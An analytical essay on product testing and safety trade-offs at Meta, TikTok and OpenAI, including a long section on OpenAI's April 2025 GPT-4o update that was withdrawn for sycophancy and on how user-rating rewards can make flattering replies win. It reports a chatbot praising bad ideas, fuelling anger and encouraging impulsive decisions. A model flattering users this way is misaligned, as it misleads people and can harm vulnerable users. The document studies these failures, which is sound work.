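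Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram. They called this "a judgment call" because their findings did not strongly support a launch. They also gave weight to the enthusiasm of policy makers, journalists and academics. They advised against launching on Facebook, where older users had worried little about likes. Teenagers there had benefited about as much as on Instagram, but they made up only about 5% of users, so an average over all users would hide most of that benefit.

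Instagram planned to launch Daisy, its project to hide likes, in March 2020. A later internal document listed two options: launch it with further research and adjustments, or block it because it had missed commercial targets, including one for revenue. Instagram released it in May 2021, 14 months late, as a setting that users had to turn on. The company explained that hiding likes was "beneficial for some, and annoying to others", so it was giving people a choice.

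That explanation fits the survey results, and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which coincided with the planned launch date, may account for some of the delay. Daisy was also closer to an ordinary trade-off than Facebook's ranking fixes were, because Meta measured both the benefit and the cost. But missing a revenue target was a possible reason to block the launch, while *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* mentions no level of benefit to teenagers that would have required Meta to go ahead. Making the setting optional then protected most of the revenue but removed most of the benefit, since most people would leave it off.

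### A revenue limit on action against advertisers

Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025 (Gulf Times, *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*). Meta could reduce these ads by banning suspect advertisers, but it would lose money immediately.

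Meta set a "guardrail" on how much revenue it would give up to crack down on suspicious ads, according to Fortune (2025). The limit was 0.15%, or about $135 million. Those figures imply revenue of $90 billion, roughly what Meta earned in the first half of 2025. Over six months, Meta also earned about $3.5 billion from scam ads that it classed as carrying "higher legal risk". If the limit also covered six months, staff could give up less than 4% of that income.

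Meta also required 95% certainty that an advertiser was a fraud before banning it. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being scammers, about 90 of them would be scammers, but the rule would ban none. If Meta could only ban an advertiser or leave it alone, a 95% threshold would make sense only if banning one honest business were as bad as letting 19 scammers continue.

Meta had a third option, which was to charge likely scammers more for their ads. Horwitz and Tham, who reported the story for Reuters, say the aim was to discourage the scammers. If the higher price doesn't deter them, Meta earns more from each scam ad.

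Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents presented "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and, according to TheWrap's *Meta Rakes in Over $16 Billion on Fraudulent Ads*, said the true share was far lower. Stone also told Reuters that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the documents show Meta seeking assurance that growth teams would not object to shutting down fraudulent accounts "given the revenue impact", so revenue affected at least some decisions.

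### TikTok's holdout

When TikTok launched a safety change, it kept about 10% of its US users, roughly 15 million people including minors, without it. In December 2021 the company announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful if watched repeatedly, such as videos about extreme dieting or loneliness. It did not disclose that some users would continue without the protection. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed this in August 2026, and two US senators then raised it in a letter to TikTok (Blackburn and Blumenthal, 2026).

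Companies call this kind of holdout a backtest. TikTok's backtest ran for up to a year, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users*. The company wanted to learn whether the safer feed made people use the app less. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes a confidential review, obtained by Bloomberg, in which TikTok described the decision as "a delicate balance" between safety and being able to measure how the change affected the number of people using the app each day.

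TikTok's system randomly selected a 16-year-old boy from New York for the holdout on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide in February. The company reviewed his account in March 2023, after Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety. Of the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, about 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, and almost 10% did break them. The company wrote in its review that the protection had not applied to him "by design".

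None of this shows that the test caused his death. Nobody knows what he would have seen with the protection on, or whether it would have made a difference, and suicide rarely has a single cause. But the figures do show why TikTok needed such a protection. Moderators would not have removed most of the videos with sad themes, so reducing his exposure to them required changing the recommendations.

The 14-page review recommended shrinking future control groups to less than 1% of users and limiting tests to seven days. It noted that even a 1% group would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update. TikTok says that the 2022 test was routine, that it has since refined its testing, and that it is "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users". A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team, who worked there at the time but had not known about the test, told Bloomberg that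 such experiments are common. He thought the control group in this one was too large and that the test should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. TikTok did not respond directly to those points.

Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* points out that companies usually start with a small group, so giving this feature to 90% of users suggests that TikTok already expected it to be an improvement. That counts in TikTok's favour, because it did not make most users wait for proof that the protection was commercially harmless. The public evidence does not show whether TikTok would have withdrawn the protection if it had reduced use. Blackburn and Blumenthal asked the company whether it had ever declined or significantly changed a safety feature because of its effect on engagement, and gave it until 1 September 2026 to answer.

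Two state lawsuits allege that TikTok put limits on safety changes. Kentucky's complaint concerns a daily time limit for teenagers, which they could easily bypass. According to Manila Bulletin's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (2024), the state alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the limit cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. In the company's test, average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or about 1.4%. A time limit would seem to be meant to cut use substantially, but by this account a large fall would have prompted a redesign. TikTok said at the time that the complaint took outdated documents out of context. Massachusetts alleges more broadly that the company rejected internal recommendations to reduce problematic use because they would affect profits.

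### Safety controls that allegedly did nothing

TikTok offered users a tool called Algo Refresh to reset their recommendations. New York's lawsuit alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of the users who turned it on, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing, though they believed it had reset their feeds. TikTok allegedly compared them with users of the working tool to see how long each group stayed on the site and how much advertising revenue it brought in. A judge unsealed these claims in October 2026 (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*).

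According to the complaint, a TikTok product manager for digital wellbeing objected that the feature was about transparency and control, and wrote, "A placebo group completely conflicts with that." TikTok responded that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features "to validate the experience". It has broadly denied New York's claims, and no court has ruled on whether they are true.

Comparing the working tool with a placebo has a scientific purpose. People who reset their feeds might use the app differently because the videos changed, or because pressing the button made them feel in control, and the comparison separates these effects. However, participants in a drug trial know that they may get a placebo, whereas these users allegedly thought the tool had worked. Someone trying to escape videos about self-harm might have stopped looking for another way to avoid them.

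TikTok could have run an honest version of the experiment by giving the working tool to everyone who asked for it and showing a random half of users a message recommending it. More people in that half would have used the tool, and any later difference between the halves would probably have come from it. This design needs far more users because most people ignore such messages, but TikTok has more than enough.

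None of the 15 million users in the holdout had asked for the protection or thought they had it. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that New York argues the test still gave those users an experience that was "less safe by design". TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some tests leave part of its traffic on "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users. The two sides are using different baselines, since the holdout users were no worse off than the month before but, if the protection worked, were worse off than everyone else.

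### When a company may withhold a safety feature

Critics of technology companies often complain that there is little causal evidence about how platforms affect people. One of the best ways to get that evidence is to withhold a feature from a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with users who have it. If TikTok had given the protection to everyone at once, it would have been much harder to tell whether it worked, and parents might have relied on something useless. The protection could even have backfired, for example if users who saw fewer sad videos in their feeds searched for more extreme ones. Critics who demand causal evidence would therefore be inconsistent if they condemned every experiment that withholds a safety feature.

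Some of the anger may come from a general dislike of experiments. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge decisions such as a hospital director's choice to remind doctors of safety precautions by printing them on the back of their badges or by hanging up posters. People mostly accepted either policy when the director imposed it on everyone. Many more objected when the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to learn which worked better. This pattern appeared often across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, even though everyone in the experiments would get one of the two acceptable policies.

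The same reasoning gives TikTok a partial defence. Before it introduced the protection, no user had it. If the company had delayed the launch by a year for everyone, about 150 million Americans would have gone without it instead of 15 million, and people would probably have been less outraged.

But Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of policies that people found acceptable. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, found that people disliked company experiments no more than the worst version being compared. Many people would object to a company leaving teenagers on a feed that repeats videos about self-harm after it has built something to prevent that, whether or not it chose those teenagers at random. Their objection to the holdout therefore need not come from confusion about experiments.

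In clinical trials, researchers can ethically withhold a possibly useful treatment because participants normally learn what the trial involves and agree to join, and parents give permission for children. Ethics committees independent of the researchers can waive consent for some low-risk research. TikTok had announced in general terms that it was testing the protection, but the announcement did not tell any user that they might go without it. US rules on human research mostly cover studies that are federally funded or support an application to a regulator, so TikTok may have had no legal duty to seek outside review.

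A large trial of a risky treatment usually also has a committee that reviews the results as they come in and can stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. Some platforms already have software that can stop an experiment automatically. TikTok could have set a limit on how many more repetitive self-harm videos the holdout users saw than everyone else, and given every holdout user the protection if the difference exceeded that limit.

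Finally, experts should be truly uncertain about which treatment is better for patients. TikTok may well have been unsure whether its protection reduced harm, but the purpose it recorded was to measure the effect on daily users and other core metrics. That is uncertainty about how much the protection would hurt the business. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to let a hospital withhold a promising drug from a tenth of its patients to find out whether the drug reduced the hospital's income.

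The size of the holdout is also hard to justify on safety grounds. Suppose a serious harm happens to one in 100,000 users during the test. With 15 million people in the holdout and 135 million outside it, the smallest difference that the test could reliably detect follows from the same power calculation as before, adjusted for unequal groups:

2.8 × √(0.00001 × (1/15,000,000 + 1/135,000,000)) ≈ 0.0000024

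If the protection made no difference, there would be about 150 cases in the holdout group of 15 million. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if withholding the protection caused about 36 more cases, a 24% increase, and TikTok knew about every case. The group was therefore too small to detect a moderate effect on a rare injury, and any effect the test was likely to detect would mean dozens more people seriously hurt.

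For other purposes, the group was much larger than necessary. If watch time varied as much among TikTok's users as among those of the imaginary video app, a 10% holdout could detect a change in watch time of about 0.1%, and a 1% holdout of 1.8 million people could detect a change of about 0.3%. The larger group gave TikTok a more precise measure of the commercial cost but left more than 13 million additional people without the protection.

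Measuring exposure would take even fewer people. If one user in 100 normally saw a harmful cluster of videos, a holdout of about 80,000 could detect a 10% difference in that share. TikTok's group of 15 million was almost 200 times as large. The company could have recruited 80,000 consenting adults, kept the protection against suicide and self-harm videos on for all of them, and ended the test after a week or two. That test would not have shown whether the protection prevented deaths, but a test on 15 million people might not have shown that either.

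## User approval as evidence of safety: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' approval can also mislead a company about whether a product is safe. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users in an A/B test had liked the new version. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the chatbot flattered people, encouraged impulsive decisions and fuelled their anger. Researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. OpenAI then published an account of its tests that shows what each one measured and how much weight the company gave it.

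### Liked, useful and safe

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they want to leave a steady job to open a café serving soggy cereal, and the chatbot calls the idea brilliant. They may well click the thumbs-up button, which shows that they liked the reply. The click doesn't show whether the reply served their interests, which depends on how the café is doing a year later, or whether it was safe, which depends on whether it caused or enabled harm to them or anyone else.

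A reply can please the user without being helpful or safe. Praise for a bad poem is usually harmless, but it doesn't help the poet improve. Clear instructions for poisoning a neighbour might get a thumbs-up from the person who asked. Someone in a manic episode may be delighted when a chatbot agrees that they should stop taking their medication.

Hall and Hart (2026) tested whether the chatbots people like are also the most useful. Each of 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. Lee (2026) summarises the results in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean blog post. People whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. By the users' own account, the chatbot they liked best was not the most useful, although feeling that you have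 learned something doesn't prove that you have. The third chatbot, a popular model with no special instructions, had about the same effects as the validating one.

### Which tests could stop the launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check that an update went through. The company called only the safety evaluations "blocking".

| Check | What it measured | Blocking? | Result for the April update |
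|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | No | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it at length | No | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus replies about suicide and health | Yes, with exceptions | Good enough to proceed |
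| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | No | Good |

A chatbot that tells well-meaning users what they want to hear could still pass a test of whether it helps people carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI also tested whether its models made things up or deceived users, but it had mostly used those results to track progress, not to block launches. Its release process included no test for sycophancy, although avoiding sycophancy was part of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave.

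### How thumbs-up ratings changed the model

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

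An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. The primary signal gives an honest reply about the cereal café 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. Based on past ratings, the honest reply has a 40% chance of a thumbs-up and the flattering one a 90% chance. If the ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the two replies score:

honest reply = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering reply = 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.5 + 0.4w

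The honest reply scores higher until w reaches 37.5%, and after that the flattering one does. This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. The honest reply keeps the same lead on the primary signal, but that signal counts for less of the total.

This may also explain why each change could look beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. If three new signals all favoured agreeable replies and each made up 15% of the reward, the honest reply would still score higher with any one of them added, but the flattering reply would score higher with all three. The real interaction was probably more complicated, since the other changes included improvements to ChatGPT's memory and fresher data.

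Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about how companies train chatbots, thinks OpenAI probably trained a separate model to predict the ratings. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), he argues that when reinforcement learning uses several rewards, it will increase whichever is easiest to increase. People click thumbs-down when they are frustrated, but he has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. Hired raters have no personal stake in the plans that users describe.

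A feed ranked by engagement also learns from immediate reactions, but it only chooses among posts that people have already written. User ratings changed the model that writes the replies, so even people who had never rated anything got a more flattering chatbot. But this should have made the problem easier to catch. OpenAI had the finished model before the launch and could have asked it about a thousand bad business ideas, whereas Facebook could find out how political parties would respond to its new ranking only after launching it.

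### From good scores to rollback

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and chosen the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

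The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding.

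OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day, and users quickly complained. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

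OpenAI watched the reaction for two days, then late on Sunday 27 April changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

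OpenAI described the restored version, called GG internally, as more balanced. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH, the withdrawn update, was the default for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of these cases. A list of cases also cannot show how often ChatGPT caused or worsened a crisis.

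### Whether commerce overrode safety

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts (Willison, 2025). The Times reporting suggests this was a commercial decision. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company pays attention to return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Return visits are often a sign of usefulness, but people may also come back to a chatbot because it tells them they are geniuses, and no one can distinguish these reasons just by counting visits.

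Lambert calls the episode a training and evaluation error, and disagrees with people who think OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. He says the people who train chatbots' behaviour at leading companies don't have retention "remotely on their radar". Heavier use also costs OpenAI money. Researchers are used to trusting measurements over hunches, and OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of measurements, nearly all of them favourable.

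Lambert may well be right about the people who trained HH. But if several versions pass the safety evaluations and the company chooses the one users like and return to most, it will tend to choose a flattering one, whether or not anybody wanted a flattering model.

The other defence is that OpenAI did not yet have a test for a new kind of harm. The lack of a test explains why nobody could quantify the problem, but the harm was not very new. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor, had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of its release process. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

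OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. But in the autumn of 2024 it had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people in which the heaviest users fared worst on average. This gave OpenAI reason to doubt that return visits were a sign of success, though it did not prove that heavy use was harmful.

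A rough test would also have taken little work. Suppose 10% of the old version's replies to a set of personal questions were sycophantic, and 15% of the new version's were. By the usual rule of thumb, about 700 replies from each version would be enough to detect the difference. OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days to find out whether its experts were right. The lack of a test is therefore a good explanation for why the training went wrong, but a much weaker explanation for why OpenAI launched the update.

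### Whether flattery pays

If users reward flattery, a company that relies on their approval will keep drifting towards it. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises evidence that users do reward it, which Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers gave eleven AI models about 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case most commenters had said yes, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

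Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a more encouraging result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people various decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they leaned. An ordinary chatbot made 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet after using it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. Apparently they learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its flattery. Cheng and colleagues had compared a sycophantic chatbot with one told not to be sycophantic, so their experiment could not show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

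When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and enjoyed it less. They were also less keen to use it again, though that result was only marginally significant. Sycophancy showed no upward trend over time among 102 other models from 17 companies.

So people may like about as much flattery as ordinary chatbots already give them. If so, a company with an extremely flattering model could tone it down without losing users, but might lose some if it made an ordinary model challenge users more. This fits the complaints about HH better than it fits the A/B test, in which users preferred HH. Deciding how to invest is also less personal than deciding whether to apologise to your partner, and an average over 1,500 people would not reveal serious harm to a few vulnerable ones.

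### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even if the evidence came from rough measurements or expert judgement and A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give spot checks more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In an earlier statement, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but it still measures what users like.

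OpenAI had a sycophancy test within about three months. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). Early A/B tests also measured sycophancy, which the April A/B test had not done. The prevalence of sycophancy in a random sample of replies was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying ones.

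OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which makes a good score on a similar test less convincing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, worries in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that training against one visible form of sycophancy could eventually produce subtler forms that users don't notice. A single score can also hide differences between kinds of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three benchmarks, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, how often it agrees with the user's opinions, and how far it protects the user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas.

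OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later reported new tests for emotional reliance and for replies to people who may be delusional or manic. OpenAI ran them retrospectively on the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT had been using since mid-August. In the emotional reliance test, 51% of that version's replies complied with company policy, compared with 98% for the October version. In the mental health test, the figures were 27% and 93%. The tests concentrated on cases that existing models handled badly, so the first scores were bound to be low. But OpenAI had again released a default model before it had a test for a harm it knew about.

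Some users found GPT-5 cold, and by autumn 2025 they could choose a "friendly" personality for it. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a reason for caution, a paper in Nature titled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. According to Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026), OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but did not withdraw it until February 2026, when it still scored highest for sycophancy among the company's models.

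By August 2026, OpenAI was testing new default models in long simulated conversations with difficult users. In the self-harm simulations, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke company policy, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released the new model anyway. The company said that an online experiment had found no increase in undesirable replies and that it would investigate the discrepancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) has no section on sycophancy, though the company may still test for it.

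As in April 2025, one kind of test warned of a problem, another was reassuring, and OpenAI went ahead. This time, however, OpenAI used the online experiment to check for harmful replies, not to measure whether users liked the replies. The system card gives no margin of error for that result, and conversations about self-harm are rare enough that a small experiment could miss a large increase. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations involving self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health.

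## Rewards, costs borne by others, and competition

OpenAI could have ended up with a flattering chatbot simply by choosing the version users liked best, even if nobody there wanted flattery. Economists have three explanations for why well-meaning staff might keep making choices like this. Companies do not pay for much of the harm their products cause, they reward staff for results they can measure, and they fear that a rival will overtake them while they run more tests. These explanations predict different behaviour, though people often treat them as one.

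### Harm that other people pay for

An external cost is a cost of a company's activity that falls on people other than the company. The textbook example is a factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river, while people who fish downstream lose their income. Applied to safety testing, the argument has four premises:

1. A technology company earns more when people use its product more.
2. Some changes that increase use also cause harm.
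3. Much of this harm falls on users and outsiders, and the company does not compensate them.
4. The company pays for a test only if it expects the test to raise its profits by more than the test costs.

If all four are true, the company will run fewer safety tests than it would if it had to pay for the harm.

Suppose the imaginary video app is considering a change that would earn it $5 million. There is a 10% chance that the change would also do $100 million of harm, of which the company would bear $10 million through lost users and bad publicity. For $1 million, the company could run a test that shows for certain whether the harm is real. One time in ten, the test would stop a launch that would have cost the company a net $5 million, so it is worth $0.5 million to the company on average. That is less than the test costs, so the company doesn't run it. If the company counted everyone's losses,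 the test would prevent a net loss of $95 million one time in ten and would be worth $9.5 million.

The company would break even on the test if it bore $15 million of the harm. If it bore only $4 million, it would launch the change whatever the test showed, so the result would be worth nothing to it. When others bear part of the harm, a company may therefore run fewer safety tests and be less likely to act on the results of those it does run.

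There is good evidence that ranking by engagement increases use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, most of them from large platforms or universities. Several platforms had run long experiments that gave some users a mostly newest-first feed. In the 2020 election experiments, users with this kind of feed spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. In a Twitter experiment that began in 2016, they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. More use generally means more advertising revenue. The link is weaker for chatbots, because every extra conversation uses computing power that the company has to pay for.

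There is also evidence that harm and engagement often go together. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer a post comes to breaking the rules, the more people engage with it, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. In 2019, Facebook's analysts found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality by the company's own scoring system. Many workshop participants had seen the same pattern at their platforms, especially for political and health posts.

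Companies mostly dispute the claim that they don't pay for the harm. They told the British Parliament that users and advertisers dislike harmful content, so a platform full of it will eventually lose both. If that is true, the costs are not really borne by others.

### Whether harm drives users away

The workshop's evidence partly supports the companies. Participants generally believed that ranking partly by quality makes people more likely to keep using a platform, and most platforms give up some short-term engagement to do it. YouTube, for example, lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months watch time had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Facebook's experiment with fewer quality filters showed the same reversal over two years.

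Most launch decisions are made too early to catch this. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experiments behind them typically run for one or two weeks. A team that tested YouTube's change for two weeks would probably have recorded a loss. A harmful change can therefore look profitable to the people who decide what to launch, even if it is bad for business in the long run. Longer product tests would fix this part of the problem, even at a company that cared only about money.

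But harm, unlike low quality, does not always drive users away. Clickbait annoys the person who clicks on it, who can then blame Facebook and use it less. The women whose photographs Grok altered could not leave X in protest if they had never joined, and X reported record engagement that week. A teenager who loses sleep to late-night videos may still enjoy them. And many of the students who would have paid to get their whole university off TikTok kept using it, because leaving by themselves was worse.

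Users also rarely change settings that would protect them. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of people used any control over ranking, apart from choosing whom to follow. An internal Meta document from 2021 shows that such low use is a poor guide to what people want. Only 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. A company that treats inaction as consent will therefore overestimate how content its users are.

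Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that users stay longer on a platform that gives them what they say they want. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used survey questions about individual posts in their ranking, though, and several said that at least one of their models correlated with long-term retention. Facebook found in 2022 that a model predicting which posts people would dislike reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%, while users rated posts as more worth their time. So a company can reduce some harms by listening to users, but the published figures don't show whether doing so is profitable. In the more recent Prosocial Ranking Challenge, users spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X.

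Advertisers can also punish a company, but only if enough of them leave. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies stopped buying ads on Facebook to protest hate speech. Facebook's revenue for that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier. Some of the harm also comes from advertisers themselves, such as scammers.

A politician may be able to harm a platform's business more than thousands of its users can. In March 2026 the BBC published an investigation by Marianna Spring and Mike Radford, which MyJoyOnline republished. A member of TikTok's trust and safety team, whom the BBC calls Nick, showed the reporters the company's internal list of complaints. TikTok had given higher priority to a case in which someone had compared a politician to a chicken than to reports from two teenagers. A 17-year-old in France had reported cyberbullying, and a 16-year-old in Iraq had said that an account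 was sharing sexualised images of her. Nick believed that TikTok wanted a strong relationship with politicians so that they would not regulate or ban it.

TikTok said this "fundamentally misrepresents" its moderation, and that dedicated teams handle child safety cases in parallel. A few cases chosen by one critic could easily be unrepresentative. But if Nick is right about the motive, TikTok was responding to the risk to its own business, since politicians, unlike a girl in Iraq, can close a market to it.

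### Paying for what a company can measure

Even a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would still need its employees to work on preventing that harm. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, teachers paid for their pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure.

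Technology companies may have the same problem. Suppose that staff can spend each hour on either growth or harm reduction, and that the company measures and rewards only growth. If staff care only about maximizing their rewards from the company, they will spend every hour on growth.

Most people care about more than their bonus. An engineer at the video app, for example, might value growth work and harm reduction equally. The first hour a week on either task gives the engineer satisfaction worth $20, the second $19, the third $18 and so on. On a flat salary, the engineer divides a 40-hour week evenly. If the company then adds a bonus of $30 an hour for growth work, the engineer moves hours from harm reduction to growth until one more hour would bring the same reward on either task, which happens at 35 hours on growth and five on harm reduction. With a bonus of $40 an hour, the engineer would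 spend no time on harm reduction, despite caring about it as much as before.

Better product tests can make this worse. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employer benefits from attaching strong rewards to results it can measure precisely and weak ones to results that depend largely on luck. The company behind the video app can measure watch time far more precisely than harm reports, so it has good reason to reward engineers for watch time. But the model also shows that if harm reduction matters and the company cannot measure it, the company may do better to cut the bonus for watch time, even though it measures watch time well.

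Team goals work much like bonuses. Cunningham and colleagues describe goals that typically run for six to twelve months, with success measured against a holdout. At the end of the year, an engineer at the video app could show a promotion committee that the team's work had increased daily users by 0.4%. Another engineer might have persuaded colleagues to drop a feature that would have hurt teenagers. Because the feature never launched, that engineer has no holdout comparison to show the committee. If the committee promotes the first engineer more often, people who are good at growth will end up setting the next year's goals.

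Companies do sometimes reward harm reduction, and this argument goes too far if it assumes otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues list some measures of quality, such as the prevalence of rule-breaking posts, among typical company-wide goals, alongside daily users and revenue. They also list changes in quality among the usual measures for team goals and launches. Many companies employ teams whose whole job is to reduce rule-breaking content.

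A weaker version of the argument still holds, because companies still direct their effort at the harms they can count. A goal based on rule-breaking posts gives a team no reason to work on borderline ones. A representative of one platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works", meaning that a team can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers but will struggle to improve wellbeing in general. An internal Facebook document from 2020 described measures of how users felt about the company as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Choosing goals that teams can reach makes sense, but the harms left out may be just as serious.

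OpenAI is similarly selective about which dangerous capabilities it prioritizes. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Those criteria suit biological weapons but fit badly with a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, which is hard to measure and takes months to develop. The update also removed persuasion from the framework. According to Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, including through its Model Spec. That document's rule against sycophancy did not prevent the launch of the flattering GPT-4o nine days after the update.

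Holmström and Milgrom suggest that employers assign the tasks they can measure and the tasks they can't to different people, so that a bonus for one kind doesn't draw time away from the other. Platforms often divide work in a similar way. Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommender from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that engineers paid little attention to what was in the posts: "To us, all the content is just an ID". Ding compared the recommender team to people building a car's engine, who trust another team to build good brakes.

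Separating safety work from growth work protects the safety team's time, but the team also needs the authority to act on its results. If it must get the growth team's agreement before changing anything, the outcome will still depend on what the growth team is rewarded for.

### Instagram Reels
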